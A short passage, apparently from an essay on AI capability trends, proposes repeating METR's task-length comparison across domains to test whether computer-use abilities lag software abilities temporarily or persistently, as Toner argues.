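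A repeat of METR's comparison could help settle the dispute if it included tasks lasting from minutes to days in every domain and the same kind of professional set the task times. If computer use then lagged software by six months instead of two years, unevenness would look temporary. A lag of two years would support Toner's view, and a longer one would suggest that something about how companies build and train these systems keeps widening the gaps between their abilities.
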